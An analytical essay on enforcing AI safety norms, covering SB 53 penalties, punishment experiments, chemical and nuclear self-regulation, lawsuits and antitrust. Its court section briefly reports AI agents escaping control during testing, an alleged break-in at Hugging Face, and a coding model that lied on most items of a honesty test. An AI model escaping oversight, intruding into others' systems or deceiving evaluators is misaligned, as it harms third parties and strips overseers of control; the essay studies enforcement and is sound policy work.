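Outsiders have a much harder time seeing whether a developer finished its tests, kept its strongest model from most of its staff or postponed a training run. An evaluator with employee-like access could find out. METR's access at Anthropic included data on the computing power used for training, which should be enough to tell whether a large run had begun. An evaluator could also publish its answers without revealing secrets. A yes or no about Anthropic's current delay, for example, would not help OpenAI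 build anything. If every leading developer accepted the same check, each would have more reason to trust that a rival had paused.

A promise to keep catastrophic risk low is the hardest kind to check, because it depends on a judgement. METR reported that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Outsiders have less reason to rely on an evaluator's yes or no about such a promise, since they can't see the data and another expert who could might disagree.

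## Who punishes a developer that breaks a norm

An evaluator can report that a developer skipped its tests, but the report will change little unless somebody makes the lapse expensive. Norm enforcement means the costs that rivals, customers, staff, industry bodies or the state impose on those who break a norm. A company that cares only about money will keep to a norm when

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from breaking the norm.

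If several enforcers might act, their expected penalties add up on the left-hand side.

California's SB 53 shows how far apart the two sides can be. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Take a developer with Anthropic's revenue, about $81 billion a year. Assume that its next model would add 1% to revenue, that half of the extra revenue is profit, and that skipping tests would bring the launch forward by two months. The gain is then

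$81 billion × 1% × 2/12 × 1/2 = $67.5 million.

If the state has a 50% chance of proving the violation and winning the maximum, the expected penalty is $500,000, less than 1% of the gain. To deter this developer, the penalty would have to be $135 million. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. That would also have been too little.

The law does not define how to count violations. A court might count each skipped test separately, but the developer would have to skip 135 of them. A company officially found to have broken its word could also lose customers, staff or investors, and those losses might exceed the fine. But a developer can avoid the fine by rewriting its framework before it skips the tests, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

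### Will outsiders pay to punish?

Enforcing a norm also burdens the enforcer. A customer who drops a careless developer may end up with a worse model, and a state that sues has to pay for the case. *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) tested whether people with nothing to gain will take on such burdens. In one experiment, a student in Zurich received 100 points and could give up to half of them to a second student, who had none. A third student watched and could spend points to punish the first, who lost three points for each one spent.

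About 60% of the onlookers punished people who gave less than half. Someone who gave nothing lost 42 points on average but still ended up with 58, slightly more than the 50 they would have had from sharing equally.

Other students played a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating earned a player an extra 10 points. When the player's partner could punish, cheaters lost 25 points on average, so cheating left them worse off. When only an outsider could punish, players who cheated a cooperative partner lost about 9 points, so they still gained from cheating. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, point out that this may be because there was only one outsider. Two outsiders who each punished as much would have made cheating unprofitable, although each might have left the punishing to the other.

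This is a problem for AI safety because the victims of a catastrophe may be unable to punish anyone afterwards. Before a catastrophe, most of the people who could punish the developer are outsiders it has not yet harmed.

Onlookers were also more lenient when both players cheated. In one version, 46% punished a player who had cheated a cooperative partner, but only 21% punished a player whose partner had cheated too. If every developer shortens its tests, the public may be less likely to punish any of them.

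People can also punish the wrong person. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In each of ten rounds, students in groups of four each decided how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared project. Each token contributed paid every member 0.4 tokens, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each member earned the most by contributing nothing. After each round, members could pay to fine one another anonymously.

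In some cities, people fined members who matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as they fined free riders. Revenge seems to have been one reason, since people who had just been fined were more likely to fine generous members in the next round, perhaps because they guessed that those members had punished them. Average contributions ranged from 90% of the tokens in the most cooperative city to 29% in the least. Punishing generous members was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law, although a comparison of 16 groups cannot show that these caused it.

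Stronger penalties do not help safety if whoever imposes them is enforcing a different norm. This may have happened when the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. People who share Anthropic's view of those limits think it was punished for keeping a norm, but the Department may have thought a supplier was interfering with lawful operations.

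### Two industries that policed themselves

Companies can also set up a body to discipline one another. The US chemical industry tried a mild form of this after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one bad firm could damage them all. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

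*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) explains how little force the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The program's codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Companies graded their own progress and did not need outside verification, and the industry association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

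King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They measured each plant's reported emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, against those of plants of similar size and type. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. They found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members.

The programme covered more than emissions, so it may have prevented accidents that the study could not detect. Its codes also told members to help their suppliers and customers improve, which could have narrowed the gap between members and non-members. Still, the result fits the worry that a voluntary code works as a "smoke screen" that lets a careless company look careful. Anthropic's current plans for its own conduct share one of the programme's weaknesses because they mostly list activities rather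 than results.

The chemical industry later tightened the programme. It told Duke University's student newspaper that it had replaced the old codes and required outside verification for a new security programme (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King argues that successful programmes tend to have outside checks and face some threat from campaigners or the government.

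The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Experts from INPO and other power companies review every US reactor about every two years, and chief executives hear the criticism in person, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates as reasons it works in a slide presentation. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

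| | Responsible Care, early years | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | INPO staff and engineers from other companies |
| What a poor performer faces | Embarrassment; expulsion in theory | A low grade, pressure from other chief executives, costlier insurance |
| Who can step in if that fails | Nobody within the programme | The federal regulator, which can close the plant |

The threat in the last row has been carried out. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which ordered a shutdown in one case.

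Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with much of the American nuclear industry's improvement. The country's reactors produced less than half of their possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, and they had no major accident after Three Mile Island. Rees, in the book *Hostages of Each Other*, also treats the industry's self-regulation as a success. But INPO reviews every American reactor, so researchers have no unreviewed group for comparison, and a few decades without a meltdown provide little evidence about a risk that small.

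Both industries had a shared reputation, so that cannot explain the difference between the two programmes. But the nuclear companies had more at stake. Power companies can make electricity in other ways, so another accident might have closed every reactor in the country, while nobody was likely to close every chemical plant. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must also help pay if an accident at one plant costs more than its own insurance covers. The NRC calls these payments retrospective premiums. Taylor and Wolak also note that revenue regulation limited what reactor owners could earn by taking risks.

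AI developers have more to gain from taking risks. If their customers come to depend on AI, they may also have less to fear from a rival's accident, because governments would hesitate to shut the industry down. Taylor and Wolak describe this problem in banking, where the economy's dependence on banks protected the industry from the consequences of its failures.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said any such body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

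### Rivals, staff, customers and insurers

AI has no equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so enforcement depends on a looser group of people. Rivals could expose each other's weaknesses instead of retaliating by rushing their own work. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's released models in 2025. This was a kind of peer review, but it left out unreleased models, and INPO's reviews carry weight partly because a nuclear plant cannot easily refuse them.

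Staff can quit, which hurts a developer that is paying heavily to recruit scarce researchers. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". But resignations remove the people most likely to object next time. Through this selection, average concern for safety inside the company falls even if nobody changes their mind. A credible threat by many staff to leave together would avoid this if they never had to carry it out.

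SB 53 makes it safer for some employees to stay and complain. If a protected employee sues for retaliation and shows that reporting a danger contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill.

Customers can act faster than courts, but business buyers seem to care mainly about harm to themselves. They are therefore likely to enforce norms about security and reliability more than norms about catastrophic risk. For example, a hospital has little reason to drop a developer whose unreleased model broke into somebody else's computers.

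Insurers could charge careless developers more, as they do with careless reactor operators. But Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and if that is true, premiums will not reflect the full harm. A common fund like the nuclear industry's would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others. It would also need inspections, because on its own it could make developers less careful. If five developers split the bill for any accident equally, each would pay only a fifth of the damage it caused.

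### Courts and regulators

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The complaint accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and misleading it about safety. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

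OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The first point may be accurate, since models from other developers have also escaped their tests. But if courts accept it as an excuse, they will be as lenient as the onlookers who rarely punished a cheat when both players had cheated.

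California is seeking small fines of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court treated 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation each, the two would owe $265,000 in total. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged practices and wants a judge to order changes, which could cost the company much more. But taking back the profits is not enough to deter a company that might escape punishment, because a company with an even chance of losing in court would still keep half of the gain on average.

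Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to its users; Boone counts at least eight. Florida's complaint, from June, alleges that the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put "speed to market and commercial gain over user safety", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and has named Altman personally. Personal liability could deter an executive who would be willing to let the company pay a fine. It is not yet clear from these suits what a court will make a developer pay.

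Lawsuits like these usually follow harm or a public scandal, but many safety norms are about risks that have not yet hurt anyone. SB 53 has a similar gap, because losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, the damage reaches catastrophic scale, or the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

Developers can also argue about what their own rules mean. Gallagher describes how xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the rule did not apply to coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without clearly meeting the safeguards its framework seemed to require, and called the wording ambiguous. Outside critics disagreed, but no independent body could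 settle the matter before the release. INPO's inspectors would have settled a similar dispute themselves or could have taken it to the NRC.

The federal government could weaken the states' role. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House proposed overriding state AI laws without setting federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks. California's SB 53 already does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A federal contract could therefore free a company from some of its duties under the law.

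### How antitrust law limits a joint slowdown

Developers could enforce a norm more easily if they agreed on it and penalised anyone who broke the agreement. But in the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm.

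Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but warns that a court could readily see it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the classic offences under the Act. A company that pauses on its own avoids this problem because it makes no agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a careful rival nears AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist the rival without the rival's consent, and a court might call that an agreement.

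Joint research carries less antitrust risk. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and damages are limited to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify, possibly including joint experiments and exchanges of test results. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does not protect a joint pause.

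Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, if the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could also exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.

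Companies can already ask the Justice Department how it would apply antitrust law to a planned agreement, through a procedure called a business review. If a developer says that antitrust law prevents it from cooperating on safety, it is fair to ask whether it has requested a review.

It is reasonable for the law to scrutinize such agreements, since developers that slowed down together could also keep charging high prices for old models. But this makes self-regulation harder because, as King and Lenox note, antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry can impose on its own members. INPO's example suggests a way around this limit. INPO inspects and grades nuclear plants, while insurers and the NRC can impose the heavier penalties.

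### Incumbents, small firms and developers out of reach

A powerful regulator may end up serving the largest companies. Taylor and Wolak describe how Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company, donated to politicians' campaigns and found jobs for their friends and relatives. The company was weakly supervised and protected from competition, and it went on to take risks that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The NRC has faced similar accusations. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes NRC officials who complained in the 1980s that the commission had given in to the industry.

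Procedural rules can limit this kind of influence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must base its licensing decisions on evidence from public hearings, and its commissioners may not discuss a pending case in private with one side. Taylor and Wolak add that long hearings favour whoever can afford the most lawyers, although some agencies make companies pay the costs of participating public-interest groups. A regulator for AI could copy both rules.

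SB 53 fines only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This makes the law hard to use to keep out start-ups, but it also means small developers face almost none of its penalties. Legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. In a race where the least careful developer determines the danger for everyone, exempting small developers from fines could undo much of the law's benefit.

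Developers abroad are harder to deal with because customers can easily switch to their models, so some of the harm that a penalty prevents at home may happen anyway. SB 53 does not limit its duties to companies based in California, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States. Barring such a company from selling to American customers would be easier, unless it had already published its model's weights for anyone to download.
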